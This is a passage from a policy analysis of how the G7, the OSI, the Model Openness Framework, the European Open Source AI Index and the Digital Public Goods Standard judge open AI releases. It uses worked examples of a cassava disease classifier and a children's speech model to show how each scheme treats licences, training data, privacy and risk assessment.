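The G7's condition of technical impossibility may also rule out cases of legal doubt. In its answers, the OSI says one reason for letting developers withhold data is that they often can't be sure they have the right to share it, because what counts as public domain varies by country. This is a legal risk rather than an impossibility, and it is unclear whether the G7 would accept it. The ministers also do not define technical impossibility. Hosting hundreds of terabytes of text, for example, is expensive but possible.

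However, the G7 requires data information only in place of unreleased data, as the OSI noted, while the OSI's own definition always requires it. An institute could upload 18,000 photographs without explaining how it selected them and still use the G7's top label.

### One release under three schemes

The table below applies the three schemes to the cassava release, and then to the same release with one change. It assumes that the OSI would accept CC BY for the description of the data.

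| Version of the release | Model Openness Framework | Open Source AI Definition | G7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | Class II | Open source on the definition's wording, not on the OSI's explanation | Open Weights AI |
| Privacy law forbids sharing the photographs | Class II | Open source | Open Source AI |
| The institute publishes the photographs under an open licence | Class II, or Class I if it adds intermediate weights and training logs | Open source | Open Source AI with Open Data |
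| The licence on the weights forbids using them to set insurance premiums | No class | Not open source | Weights Available AI |

A ministry can download the same files in the first two versions. The MOF class is the same for both because White and colleagues consider only what is available, but the G7 label depends on why the data was withheld. A reviewer applying the G7's labels therefore needs to record that reason in another column of the inventory, with some evidence for it.

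The insurance clause has the largest effect, although it doesn't change what outsiders can inspect. Because of the clause, the MOF and the OSI's definition put a release with nearly every component in the same position as a closed model. The G7 has a name for such a release, but it would give the same name to the weights alone under the same restriction, so the name doesn't show that the training code, test photographs and documentation were also released.

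BLOOM, a large language model built by an international group of volunteers, is a real example of this. White and colleagues do not give it a class because its licence, one of the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), forbids certain uses. The OSI's volunteers objected only to its licence, and it would be Weights Available AI under the G7's wording. Yet in July 2025 the European Open Source AI Index ranked BLOOMZ, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, third of 99 text models for openness. The index gives credit for each thing a developer publishes, while the other schemes treat an unrestricted licence as a condition for everything else.

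### Open-washing

Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University in the Netherlands founded the European Open Source AI Index to document "open-washing", or claiming more openness than a release contains. A typical method is to put an open-source licence on one component and advertise the whole system as open. The founders warn that the EU's AI Act makes open-washing more tempting, because it regulates open systems differently but, in their view, doesn't define openness.

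The European Open Source AI Index assesses each system on 14 criteria, which cover the training data and weights of both the base model and the finished version, the training code, five kinds of documentation or publication, the hardware, the licences, and access methods. The list had grown to 123 systems by 27 August 2026. In its news pages, the index has accused Proton of setting "a new record in open-washing" with its assistant Lumo, and has found that the German project OpenGPT-X fell short of its own claims.

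A model's rank in the index doesn't show whether its developer is open-washing. A developer who publishes little and claims little can rank low without misleading anyone, and the index placed Google's BERT 20th of 99 in July 2025 despite describing the 2018 model as the "original sin" of open-washing in language models. Rank also doesn't show whether a system meets a particular definition of openness, so a reviewer has to check the separate criteria. LLM360's Crystal came 86th, though it appears to be the CrystalCoder model that passed the OSI's test. The index's entry for Crystal may be incomplete, or the index may give credit for papers and packaging that the OSI doesn't require.

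Custom licences are a common way for a release to look more open than it is. *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026), by the software analyst firm RedMonk, mentions the "Modified MIT License" on some models from Moonshot's Kimi series and from Mistral. The MIT licence is one of the most permissive in use, but RedMonk considers the modified version neither MIT nor open source. White and colleagues found licences that forbid training other models on a model's output, and some that require users to negotiate a new licence once they meet a certain condition. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025) reports that custom licences are becoming more popular and that many restrict use. The inventory should therefore record what a licence permits as well as its name.

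Even a genuine open licence may be invalid. A developer who fine-tunes one of Meta's Llama models and publishes the result under Apache 2.0 is offering rights that Meta never gave. RedMonk's scan would still count the model as Apache-licensed. The problem could be widespread, because 17 of the 123 systems on the index were built on Llama models by other developers, though not all 17 necessarily have the wrong licence. Recording each system's base model and its terms in the inventory would help identify such cases.

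RedMonk scanned about 2.9 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and found that almost 70% had no licence. More than two thirds of the rest had an OSI-approved licence, which is roughly a fifth of all the models. Without a licence, a cautious ministry has to assume that it lacks permission to use a model, even if the model is described as open on its page.

### Missing data behind an open label

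An open licence on a model's weights is not evidence that its training data is available. In *Reflections from AI Impact Summit 2026*, Gimpel and Taneja (2026), who both work for the DPGA's secretariat, wrote that data from Hugging Face suggests "a collapse in transparency in AI development". The data most probably comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence* by Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), who had access to Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025.

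*Economies of Open Intelligence* covers the 200 most downloaded models of each week, 2,875 in total, which accounted for about half of all downloads. Trained annotators recorded whether each model's training data was documented and available. The yearly shares below, which also cover licences, are from a later version of the paper.

| Share of downloads | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
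| Training data disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Training data not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |
| Licence permitting open use | 81.4% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 55.1% |
| No documented licence | 17.3% | 29.5% | 27.7% | 31.2% |

In 2025, for the first time, people downloaded models with undisclosed data more often than models with available data. The share with open-use licence terms fell sharply in 2023 and has changed little since, while the share with available data kept falling. Looking only at licences would therefore miss most of the recent decline in openness, which is in data.

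"Collapse" fairly describes the change in downloads, but it is less certain that developers have become more secretive. Up to 2022, about 77% of downloads were of models with the same basic design as BERT, which turn text into numbers for searching or sorting it. By 2025 their share was 33%, and people were downloading many more chatbots and image generators. This shift in demand could explain some of the fall in transparency. According to the study, downloads are also only a proxy for use, and the records omit models that developers later deleted.

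The figures don't show how many downloads were of open-source AI either. Longpre and colleagues originally wrote that open-weight models had overtaken "truly open source" ones. Their later version instead compares open-weight models with those that meet the OSI's criterion for documenting training data. The narrower wording is correct because the annotators did not check for training code, which the OSI also requires. The share of open-source AI must be below 39.8% unless many developers described their data thoroughly without releasing it, but only 2.9% of the 2025 downloads were of models whose data was disclosed but unavailable.

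### Whether the binary definition matters if few models meet it

RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* bluntly makes a common objection to the OSI's definition, that hardly anyone has adopted it. RedMonk sorted 68 prominent models by the G7's labels shortly after the ministers published them. Twenty-eight were closed, 20 were Weights Available AI and 20 were Open Weights AI. None qualified as Open Source AI, with or without open data. IBM had documented its training in detail but had not released the code, and DeepSeek had published only some of its training code.

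RedMonk asks whether a definition matters if no major competitive model can meet it. It sees the G7's labels as a way to avoid this problem, because developers can advertise "open weights" and reserve "open source" for code. It also thinks no single definition could have pleased both those who insist on releasing data and those who consider that impractical.

The OSI has given several answers, though none is a direct reply to RedMonk. When critics attacked the definition in 2024, the OSI responded that version 1.0 was a necessary starting point with room for change, according to FOSS Force's (2025) summary. In its FAQ, the OSI argues that requiring all training data to be open would have confined open-source AI to a tiny niche.

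The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) argues that weights alone are not enough, because people who download them inherit the developer's decisions about data and training without being able to examine or undo them. The OSI adds that about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face, so a few developers' decisions affect a great many users. It notes that five of the ten most used models in a Mozilla report have an OSI-approved licence, but concedes that this doesn't mean they meet the definition.

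RedMonk is right about leading models. The OSI's evidence supports it, since half of the ten most used models have open licences and the OSI doesn't claim that any of them is open-source AI. But RedMonk considered only commercially competitive models, so it left out OLMo and Pythia, which provide their data, code and weights. A definition can also be useful even if few models meet it. The G7 built its second label on the OSI's requirements, and the DPGA's community of practice recommended the definition in 2024 instead of writing its own.

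Low adoption is also a weaker objection for digital public goods than for the AI industry, because a public agency looking for a leaf classifier has little reason to care whether the classifier competes with the largest language models. In a related point about the DPG Standard, Gimpel and Taneja suggest that developers of smaller models for specific tasks may find it easier to license all their training data.

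## Checking an AI system against the Digital Public Goods Standard

Suppose the cassava institute gives up its plan to sell access to its photographs and publishes all 20,000 under CC BY 4.0, a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. The classifier is now open source under both the OSI's definition and the G7's labels. To be recognised as a digital public good (DPG), the institute still has to apply to the Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA), and openness meets only some of the standard's nine indicators.

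An authorised representative fills in a form on the website of the Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA). The DPGA's *DPG Review Policy* makes the questions and every submitted application public, so a ministry can later read what the institute claimed.

### Purpose, licences and ownership

The institute begins by linking the classifier to specific targets under the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). This is easy for a tool that helps small farmers save their crops but harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because the DPGA asks for only the most relevant goals and an explanation for each.

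Licensing is where most well-known models would fail. Mirón Torres set out the terms that the DPGA has accepted since May 2025:

| Component | What it includes | Accepted terms |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Every dataset used to train, validate and test the system | A licence that conforms to the Open Definition |
| Code for building the model | Data processing, training, validation and testing | An OSI-approved licence |
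| Other code | Inference code, supporting libraries and tools | An OSI-approved licence |
| Architecture | Type of model, layers and structure | An OSI-approved licence |
| Parameters | Weights, coefficients, optimisers and hyperparameters (settings chosen for training) | Terms that conform to the Open Source Definition |

The Open Definition is a standard for open data and content. A licence that meets it can require credit, or require people to share modified versions on the same terms, but cannot forbid commercial use. The DPGA is therefore stricter about an AI system's data than about a collection of textbooks, which can qualify with a non-commercial licence.

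For parameters, the DPGA accepts any terms that have the same effect as an open-source licence, even if the OSI has never approved them, probably because it is legally unclear whether copyright covers parameters. A clause forbidding the use of the classifier to set insurance premiums would still disqualify it.

Developers who build on someone else's model may fail the data rule even if their own data is open. Mirón Torres wrote that all data used in an AI system must be open and available, which on a plain reading includes the data used to train the base model. The banana growers who fine-tuned the cassava weights could qualify because the cassava photographs are open, but a health ministry that fine-tuned a Llama model on its own openly licensed leaflets could not, because Llama's training data is not open. The base model's name is only an optional entry in the documentation, so a reviewer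 may have to ask for it.

Ownership is usually simpler. The institute needs a public document, such as a copyright notice or terms of service, that shows who owns the system. If a university contributed the photographs and a contractor wrote the code, the institute should establish who holds the rights to each before applying.

### Platform independence

If a system needs a closed product, the applicant has to show that switching to an open one takes only minimal configuration changes. The leaf classifier runs on an ordinary phone and should pass easily. If the app could show outbreaks only on a commercial map, the institute would need to demonstrate that an open map works too.

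This test is less convincing when the closed product is a model. Suppose the app sends each diagnosis to a commercial chatbot, which writes advice for the farmer in the local language. The institute could point out that an open-weight model accepts the same requests and that switching means editing one line of code. That would be enough for a database, because two databases with the same records return the same answers, but two language models answer the same request differently. The replacement might recommend the wrong pesticide, and the institute's test results would no longer apply to the system farmers were using.

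The Digital Public Goods Alliance requires alternatives to be "functional", so a reviewer could reasonably ask for test results from the system using the open model. Read literally, the data rule would also require the replacement to have open training data, which few language models have.

Before 2025, the Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA) instead used this indicator to ask AI developers whether they would update the training data, how this would change the model and how they would tell users. It asked these questions in the *Open AI Guide*, its interim instructions for applicants. A maintenance plan is now an optional part of the data documentation.

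### What the documentation has to contain

For the code, developers have to supply instructions on installing, modifying and deploying it, as for any software. AI developers also have to document the model and the data. They may use any template and combine the documents, as long as they cover these points:

| Document | Part | Minimum contents |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Overview | Name, version, date, developer, description, contact details |
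| | Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses for which the model is unsuitable |
| | Performance | Accuracy and other relevant measures |
| | Limitations | Known weaknesses, ways it fails, possible biases |
| Data documentation | Overview | Name, version, date, creator or maintainer, uses |
| | Technical details | Origin, meaning and structure of the fields, identifiers, links to standard vocabularies, quality, limitations |
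| | Composition | Number and format of the records, labels, division into training and test sets |
| | Collection and processing | Sources, method of collection, cleaning, labelling |

Some of the optional items in *Documentation*, the Digital Public Goods Alliance's guide to this indicator, matter as much as the required ones. They include results for separate subgroups, estimates of uncertainty, and information about consent.

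Suppose the institute tests its classifier on 1,800 photographs of a common cassava variety and gets 95% right, then on 200 of a rare variety and gets 60% right. The overall accuracy is

(0.95 × 1,800 + 0.60 × 200) / 2,000 = 91.5%

A model card with only this figure would meet the minimum for performance. A farmer who grows the rare variety would have no warning that four diagnoses in ten are wrong, unless the institute listed the problem under limitations or in its risk assessment.

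The institute would probably meet the indicators on data extraction and open standards easily. It could let users export a season's diagnoses as a CSV file, and it could list the standards it followed.

### Privacy and the questions added in 2025

In September 2025 the DPGA added mandatory privacy questions for applicants whose products handle personal data. Taneja (2025), in *DPGA Launches Strengthened Privacy and Data Security Framework for Digital Public Goods Standard*, presented the additions as six requirements, covering data minimisation, consent, transparency about use, privacy by design, retention, and control of access. Some questions serve two requirements, so an applicant has five to answer:

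- Is this the minimum amount of personal data that the product needs to work properly?
- How does the product tell users that it is collecting their data?
- Which privacy policy or other document explains consent, the reasons for collecting the data and the handling of users' requests?
- Where does the product process personal data, and which components give access to it?
- Which mechanisms does it have for deleting personal data?

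New applicants have to answer the questions at once, and existing DPGs at their annual review. The questions came from a group of privacy professionals that the Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA) and the Open Knowledge Foundation convened in April 2024. The group also considered formal privacy impact assessments, which many organisations already carry out. According to the DPGA's *Enhanced Privacy Framework for the DPG Standard*, these mostly evaluate how an organisation operates a product, while the DPGA reviews only design. The Standard Council therefore reduced them to short questions that a small team could answer. In that report, the deletion question was still yes-or-no. The September version is better because the applicant has to describe a mechanism.

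These questions suit the cassava app, which might store farmers' phone numbers, better than they suit the model. Suppose a farmer finds their face in the background of a training photograph and asks the institute to remove it. The institute can delete the picture from its server, but not from the computers of everyone who has downloaded the dataset. The model was also trained on that picture, and retraining it without the picture would not withdraw the weights already published.

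Privacy and openness conflict more sharply in AI systems than in ordinary software. A clinic can run an open-source records system without publishing any records, but a developer who trains an AI system on those records has to publish them for the system to become a DPG. In practice, developers have to remove personal data before training. The cassava institute could delete faces and replace exact coordinates with the district, which would still let an auditor see which regions were missing.

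Until the 2025 rules, the DPGA accepted AI models only if they involved no personal data or if developers could easily deal with the privacy concerns. Yet the sample answer in its interim guide described a model that diagnoses malnutrition from young children's faces.

The DPGA also published a voluntary annex of good practices, including impact assessments, encryption, staff training records and independent ethics review. One suggestion is federated learning, in which several institutions train a shared model without handing over their data. Hospitals might use it to build a diagnostic model while keeping their records on their own computers. Such a model would follow the privacy advice but fail the licensing indicator, because nobody could download its training data.

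### Evidence for "do no harm by design"

The ninth indicator's older parts, on personal data, illegal content and harassment, still apply where relevant. An AI developer must also submit a five-part risk assessment, which the DPGA based on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. Mirón Torres explained that developers have to show how they tested for bias, fairness, transparency and security, and whether they took appropriate measures against any harm they identified.

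Under proportionality, developers describe how the system affects people, especially vulnerable groups, and state whom they consulted and which principles they followed. The cassava institute should explain that a false alarm can lead a poor family to uproot healthy food plants, and that a missed infection can spread to the neighbours. It should also report what farmers said when it asked them about these errors. If a developer consulted nobody, it would have to leave that answer blank, and the public could at least see the omission.

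The part on bias and fairness covers how the developer looks for biases and corrects them, including the choice of thresholds. The classifier produces a probability p that a plant is diseased, and the institute has to decide how high p must be before the app advises uprooting it. If uprooting a healthy plant costs a, and leaving a diseased one costs b, uprooting is cheaper on average when

p > a / (a + b)

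If a missed infection is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.2. For a family with only a few plants, losing a healthy one might be as bad as missing an infection, which puts the threshold at 0.5. A single setting can therefore favour large farms over small ones even if the model is equally accurate for both. The developer needs to state how harmful it assumed each error to be, and for which farmers.

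For risks and harms, the DPGA asks applicants to describe validation tests, possible misuse or unintended use, ethical considerations and guardrails. The institute might mention that insurers could use the classifier to refuse cover. The developer of a chatbot would have much more to discuss, including the possibility that people fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The DPGA sets no level of severity above which it would reject a system for the harms its developer honestly reports.

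Mitigations include checks on accuracy, quality assurance, robustness, security and human oversight. The app could refuse to diagnose a blurred photograph and recommend that an agricultural adviser inspect the plant before anyone digs it up. But both measures are part of the app, so someone who takes only the weights can leave them out. A reviewer should therefore ask which mitigations would remain if another developer built a different app around the model.

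The last part, transparency, covers whether people can understand how the system reaches its results and whether they know they are dealing with AI. The institute could highlight the spots on a leaf that most affected the diagnosis. The developer of an image generator would instead explain how it labels generated pictures.

This is a sensible list of topics, and a developer who takes it seriously will probably find problems before release. But the published requirements include no minimum accuracy, no standard tests and no rule for weighing benefits against harms. The duty to mitigate also applies only to harm that the developer has identified, so a careless team that finds no problems may have less to account for than a careful team that reports twelve and has solved ten.

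### What became of the 2024 proposals

The DPGA's community of practice had proposed a longer list of duties in August 2024. Gimpel reports that members debated how much they could make mandatory without overburdening small teams. The Standard Council kept the core of the list and lightened most of the paperwork.

| Proposal in 2024 | Result in the 2025 rules |
|---|---|
| Evidence of testing for bias, fairness, security and transparency, and of mitigation | Mandatory |
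| Measures to explain outputs and ensure human oversight | Mandatory topics in the risk assessment |
| Risk assessment for the intended use | Mandatory in the five-part form; more comprehensive frameworks only encouraged |
| Estimate of the carbon footprint of training | Optional entry on the model card |
| Responsible use guide | Dropped as a separate document; the model card covers intended and unsuitable uses |
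| Plan for applying safety-by-design principles | Dropped as a separate document |
| Standard templates from the DPGA | The DPGA suggests examples but accepts any template |

The community of practice had doubts about the carbon estimate. It depends heavily on a country's electricity supply and the age of the hardware, so a small team with old machines in a country that burns coal would look worse than a rich laboratory running on hydropower. Making the estimate optional loses little, but the lack of a common template matters more, because the group wanted one partly so that people could compare applications. Two leaf classifiers can now both pass even if their risk assessments share almost no measurements.

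### Who decides, and what they check

Two people review each application, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Application FAQs*, and they may ask outside experts about particular indicators. Both reviewers work for the Alliance, and one mainly coordinates with experts while the other mainly coordinates with the applicant. The review policy assigns the final decision to the secretariat's technical coordinator, but it also makes the reviewers responsible for that decision.

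The DPGA expects a review to take four to eight weeks. The only possible results are "DPG" and "Ineligible", and an applicant who doesn't answer a request for clarification in time is automatically ineligible.

Under the review policy, reviewers read the submitted evidence and ask for clarifications. The policy doesn't provide for them to run the model or repeat its tests, so if the institute claims 91.5% accuracy, the DPGA relies on the institute for that figure. The evidence for the "do no harm" requirement is therefore largely self-reported.

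The strict openness rules partly make up for this. Anyone who doubts the figure can download the weights, the code and the test photographs and calculate it again, which would be impossible with a closed system. The public can also challenge a product's status, and the review team has to consider their objections. But a volunteer can't use the files to check whether the institute consulted farmers. It is also unclear how many people have the time and skill to repeat a developer's tests unpaid.

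Recognition lasts for one year. Sixty days before it expires, the DPGA's system creates a renewal application from the previous answers. If the owner does nothing, the system submits those answers unchanged, and reviewers assess them against the latest version of the Standard. This saves work for the owner of a stable software product but is risky for an AI system, because the answers may repeat old accuracy figures after a disease has changed or a new variety has become popular.

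The policy provides for removing a product between reviews if it loses its open licence or its relevance to the SDGs. It has no equivalent rule for a product that turns out to be harmful. Someone who discovered in month three that the classifier was labelling healthy crops as diseased would have to use the general procedure for objections, which has no deadline.

### Responsibility after release

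The DPGA still limits its review to the design of the core product. Suppose the institute documents the model's 60% accuracy on the rare variety, a company abroad builds a new app around the weights, and an agricultural agency distributes that app in a region where everyone grows the rare variety. The institute has done what the DPGA required. The Standard imposes no duties on the company or the agency because neither applied for recognition.

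Stinckwich and colleagues criticise this gap in their United Nations University study. They want governance to continue throughout an AI system's life, with repeated testing, a response to incidents and ways for people to contest decisions and get redress. They recommend "responsibility maps", which would set out who is answerable at each stage from developer to user. They also want funders and public buyers to consider regular reports on outcomes when renewing support, instead of relying on the original certificate.

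Gimpel and Mirón Torres replied on behalf of the DPGA that mapping responsibility across the whole chain is a task for the wider ecosystem, where governments and other members can help through licensing and procurement. They added that the model card, data documentation and risk assessment already cover most of the additional evidence that the study recommends requesting from applicants.

The DPGA is right that it can't impose duties on an agency that adopts a DPG without telling anyone, though a procurement office can. But the DPGA could ask more of the developers who apply. A procedure for reporting and handling errors is currently an optional part of the data documentation. If the DPGA made it mandatory and extended it to the model, the agency would have somewhere to report dead plants, and the institute would have a reason to warn other users.

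The claim that applicants already supply the evidence is overstated. The study calls for evaluation in the context where people will use a system, while a single average can meet the DPGA's minimum for performance. Gimpel and Mirón Torres also called the risk assessment "recommended", but the DPGA's documentation guide lists it as required. They may have meant the more comprehensive frameworks, which are voluntary. Applicants should treat the five-part assessment as compulsory until the DPGA clarifies this.

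### How many AI systems have passed

The Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA) had three AI systems in its registry in July 2026. A month earlier, Tshilidzi Marwala had written in his foreword to the United Nations University study that there were none. The foreword is inconsistent with the study's summary, which refers to "very few" AI systems that meet the Standard, and with its introduction, which refers to very few that the DPGA had "tentatively approved".

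Marwala's figure was probably out of date. The foreword describes the Standard as still being adapted to AI, though the DPGA had finished adapting it a year earlier. Marwala may also have excluded the tentative approvals, but the DPGA's review policy has no such category. New approvals between June and July could explain a rise from zero to three, but not why the study had already counted a few.

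Neither the study's summary nor the reply to it from the Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA) names the three systems, so it is unclear which they are and when the DPGA first approved them. The timeline in the DPGA's *2025 State of the DPG Ecosystem* lists the recognition of Wikipedia, Mastodon and the Tor Browser, but no AI system.

The first approvals could date from before May 2025, because the DPGA already had rules for AI models. In the GitHub discussion *Sources of Open AI models must also be open?*, the software developer iperdomo (2022) asked whether a speech-recognition model could qualify if its makers couldn't publish the children's voices they had trained it on. Mirón Torres listed the requirements there in May 2023: developers had to use open training data, release the model's source code under an OSI-approved licence, and document the process well enough for others to reproduce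 it. A model could pass on those terms without the model card or the five-part risk assessment that the DPGA now requires.

Annual renewal makes the date of first approval less important. Any system that passed under the old rules would have needed a new DPGA review under the current version by about the middle of 2026. Unless a review ran late, all three systems on the July list should have met the 2025 requirements.

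People could also confuse this count with the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPGs for AI Collection*, a separate selection of products useful for building AI. The collection includes datasets and ordinary software as well as models, so a dataset of African speech could belong to it without being an AI system. Its products must meet further criteria, such as relevance to places with few resources.

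More applications may follow. In November 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance announced that Kazakhstan would work with the Asian Development Bank and the United Nations University to test ways to develop and share AI-based digital public goods. The French foundation Inria plans to nominate Pl@ntNet, a biodiversity platform that identifies plants from photographs. If Inria submits it as an AI system, it will have to show that every photograph used in training has an open licence.

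## Deciding how much of the training data must be open

To become a digital public good (DPG), Pl@ntNet would need an open licence for every training photograph, because the Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA) makes no exceptions to its open data rule. A system can't qualify, however useful it is, if privacy law, copyright or a promise to the people recorded prevents publication of any of its training data. This rule is the most disputed of the DPGA's requirements for AI.

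### Viewing, obtaining and licensing data

People often mean different things when they call data "available". Data is viewable if anyone can look at it, for example on a public web page. It is obtainable if people can get a complete copy, perhaps after paying or signing an agreement. It is openly licensed if the rights holder has given everyone permission to copy, change and republish it for any purpose.

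| Data | Viewable by anyone | Obtainable | Openly licensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on a news site | Yes | Usually, by copying the pages | No |
| MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records | No | Yes, after a training course and under a special licence | No |
| The cassava photographs under CC BY 4.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clinic's own patient files | No | No | No |

The discussion that iperdomo started on the Standard's GitHub page covered MIMIC-III because a candidate for DPG status had used it. Researchers around the world can get the records but can't pass them on freely, so a model trained on them fails the Standard. Mirón Torres wrote that data must be both "open and available", so an open licence on a dataset nobody can download would not be enough either.

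The same distinction can exclude a model trained on public web pages. Suppose a developer trains a language model on a million pages, then publishes their addresses and the program that collected them. No page has changed since, so anyone can rebuild the dataset exactly. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) could accept the model, because its definition lets developers list public data instead of sharing it. The DPGA could not, because the developer doesn't own the pages and has no right to put an open licence on them. If 80,000 of the pages already had an open licence, the developer could train a model on those alone and apply with that, though it would probably be much weaker.

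Permission to collect data is also different from permission to republish it. Tarkowski (2025), in *Data Governance in Open Source AI*, a paper for Open Future and the OSI, points out that copyright and privacy law often forbid people to scrape and use public data. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, the United States generally lets people scrape public web data unless the site's owner has put up technical barriers, while the European Union restricts the processing of personal data even when it is on a public page. Singapore's regulator said in July 2026 that developers may use publicly available personal data without consent, but must assess whether data behind a paywall or registration page still counts as publicly available (IDM, *Singapore Clarifies When AI Can Scrape Personal Data*, 2026). A developer in Singapore could therefore lawfully train a model on data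 it has no right to publish.

An open licence doesn't settle privacy questions either. A photographer can license a picture but can't waive the privacy rights of the person in it. A reviewer therefore has to check the licence and the personal data separately.

### The case for requiring all the data

Nordhaug considered three features of DPGs dependent on training data: relevance to the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), platform independence and doing no harm by design. Gimpel and Mirón Torres repeated in 2026 that training data keeps all three "meaningful". Neither post explains in detail how, and the argument is much stronger for some features than for others.

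The case for open training data is strongest for platform independence. If the cassava institute closes, a ministry with the weights can still run and fine-tune the classifier, but it would need the data to train a different architecture for cheaper phones. It could instead train a smaller model to imitate the old one, but the new model would also learn the old one's mistakes.

The training data also helps people find the cause of harm. An outsider can test a speech model and discover that it misunderstands rural speakers. With the training data, they can also count the rural speakers in it and check the transcripts of their speech for errors. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data considers provenance, the record of where data came from and what people did to it, necessary for tracing training data to its source and useful for fairness audits. However, a developer can publish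 this record without publishing the data, so the need for provenance is partly an argument for better documentation.

Government users have a legal reason to want open training data. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that organisations using someone else's model in the EU can face enforcement action if they fail to assess whether its developer processed personal data unlawfully. A ministry can make that assessment more easily if it can search the training data.

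The argument from SDG relevance is weak. A model that detects tuberculosis in X-rays helps patients whether or not anyone can download the X-rays.

The DPGA also hopes that a strict rule will lead to more open data. According to Gimpel, some members of its community of practice feared that a looser rule would waste an opportunity for advocacy. Open data is in short supply. Ayodeji (2025), who works for the DPGA's secretariat, described discussions with the creators of more than ten datasets on subjects such as African languages, air pollution and forests. Missing or unclear licences had caused long delays, and governments kept some datasets closed. Ayodeji also found that many people see datasets as commercial assets to sell or withhold.

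A label that rewards publication gives the owners of such assets a reason to reconsider, but it does little for a team that lacks the consent of the people in its data, or the money to clean it. Developers also have to value the label, and with so few AI systems in the registry, there is little sign that it has changed their behaviour. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Open Data for Public Interest AI* takes a more direct approach, asking supporters to identify the technical barriers to open training data and to fund tools that remove them. Ayodeji's team began a toolkit for this purpose and found that the existing DPGs in it mostly help people collect data, and few help them check or process it.

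### The case against

Published data is hard to withdraw once others have copied it. In *AI system development*, the French data protection authority (CNIL) rejects the idea that European privacy law prevents AI innovation, but warns that personal data in training sets puts people at risk. Other data is dangerous because of what can be learned from it, though a developer may be able to remove it before training.

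The most obviously useful systems that the rule excludes are in health. In the GitHub discussion, jaanli, a visiting professor at the University of Tartu, gave the example of ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical records that people at the university had retrained in Estonian. Estonia had 414 residents of African descent in 2011, so its doctors see few cases of diseases such as sickle cell anaemia. An American research programme had health records from up to 78,040 people who identified as Black, African American or African. A hospital in New York can't lawfully send its records to Tartu, but a model trained on American records could give Estonian doctors some of that knowledge. jaanli argued that if developers could use only open data, patients from small minorities might go without potentially life-saving tools.

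This is a good argument for sharing models trained on private records, but a less complete one for calling them DPGs, because ClinicalBERT already has an open-source licence and an Estonian hospital can use it without the DPGA's approval. Excluding such models matters when funders or ministries use the registry as a shortlist. It could also lead developers who want recognition to train on a narrower open dataset and end up with a model that is worse for the patients jaanli had in mind.

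Communities can have objections that individual consent doesn't resolve. Suppose 300 speakers of a small language each agree to let a school record them. The DPGA requires a licence that allows commercial use, so the community can't offer the recordings to teachers and refuse them to a company that sells translation software. Tarkowski describes growing concern about "digital colonialism", in which people in poorer countries lose control over data about themselves and come to depend on technology made elsewhere. One policymaker whom Stinckwich and colleagues interviewed mentioned Pacific languages with only a few thousand speakers, which have almost no market value. Speakers of such a language have a lot to gain from a shared speech model, because no company is likely to build one for them, but they have little power to bargain over the recordings afterwards.

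The DPGA accepts part of this criticism. In *Navigating the Paradox of Open*, Gimpel (July 2026) wrote that openness can empower well-resourced organisations at the expense of historically disadvantaged communities. AI companies' crawlers were also raising the running costs of open projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The DPGA published a playbook of defences, including limits on download speed, paid access and deliberately corrupted data, and compared them with the Standard's definition of openness. These defences may help a project like Wikipedia keep its servers running, but they can't protect someone whose medical record is already in a public dataset.

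### A speech model trained on children's voices

On GitHub, iperdomo raised the case of children's recordings. The obstacle was parental consent, which would be laborious and complex to obtain.

Suppose a university has recorded 2,000 pupils reading aloud and used the recordings to train a model that shows teachers which words each child finds difficult. Of these pupils, 1,500 speak the capital's dialect and 500 a rural one. The pupils' parents agreed to the research but not to publication. To make the model a DPG, the university has to go back to the parents and explain that anyone could download the recordings, keep them for ever and use them for any purpose the law allows.

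Suppose 80% of parents in the capital agree and 40% in the countryside.

| | Before | After asking again | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital dialect | 1,500 | 1,200 | 75% | 86% |
| Rural dialect | 500 | 200 | 25% | 14% |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,400 | 100% | 100% |

The university can retrain the model on recordings of the remaining 1,400 children and publish those recordings. The new model could satisfy the rule on data, but it would probably make more mistakes with rural pupils, since its training data would include 200 of them instead of 500. Documenting the imbalance, however thoroughly, would not reduce those mistakes.

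Removing names from the files would not make the recordings anonymous, because a classmate can recognise a voice. Software can disguise the voices, but it would also change some of the features that distinguish children's speech from adults', and the model has to learn those features. Even when a parent agrees, the child will have to live with the decision as an adult.

The university could start again with openly licensed recordings of adults. It would then want to test the model on the 2,000 recordings of children it already has. But the DPGA's rule covers test data as well as training data. Read literally, the rule would disqualify a model because of this test even if it could otherwise have passed, so the university would have a better chance of recognition if it skipped the test. This is a flaw even for people who want all training data to be open. The DPGA could correct it by allowing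 extra tests on private data, provided the developer also published an open test set.

One participant in the GitHub discussion suggested judging the software by itself, even if its makers had trained it on proprietary data. The university could apply to have its code recognised as open software, but a ministry that downloaded only the code would have an untrained program that could not recognise words.

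The university's remaining choice is to keep the model trained on recordings of all 2,000 children, publish its weights and code under open licences, and describe the recordings without releasing them. If the law forbids sharing the recordings, the model could count as open source under both the OSI's definition and the G7's labels. Schools could run it and developers could adapt it. The DPGA would reject it, although it would probably be the best of these models for the pupils. The reason for rejecting it must be that outsiders can't check the data or retrain the model. Substitutes for publishing the data can reduce that problem, some more than others.

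### What the substitutes allow

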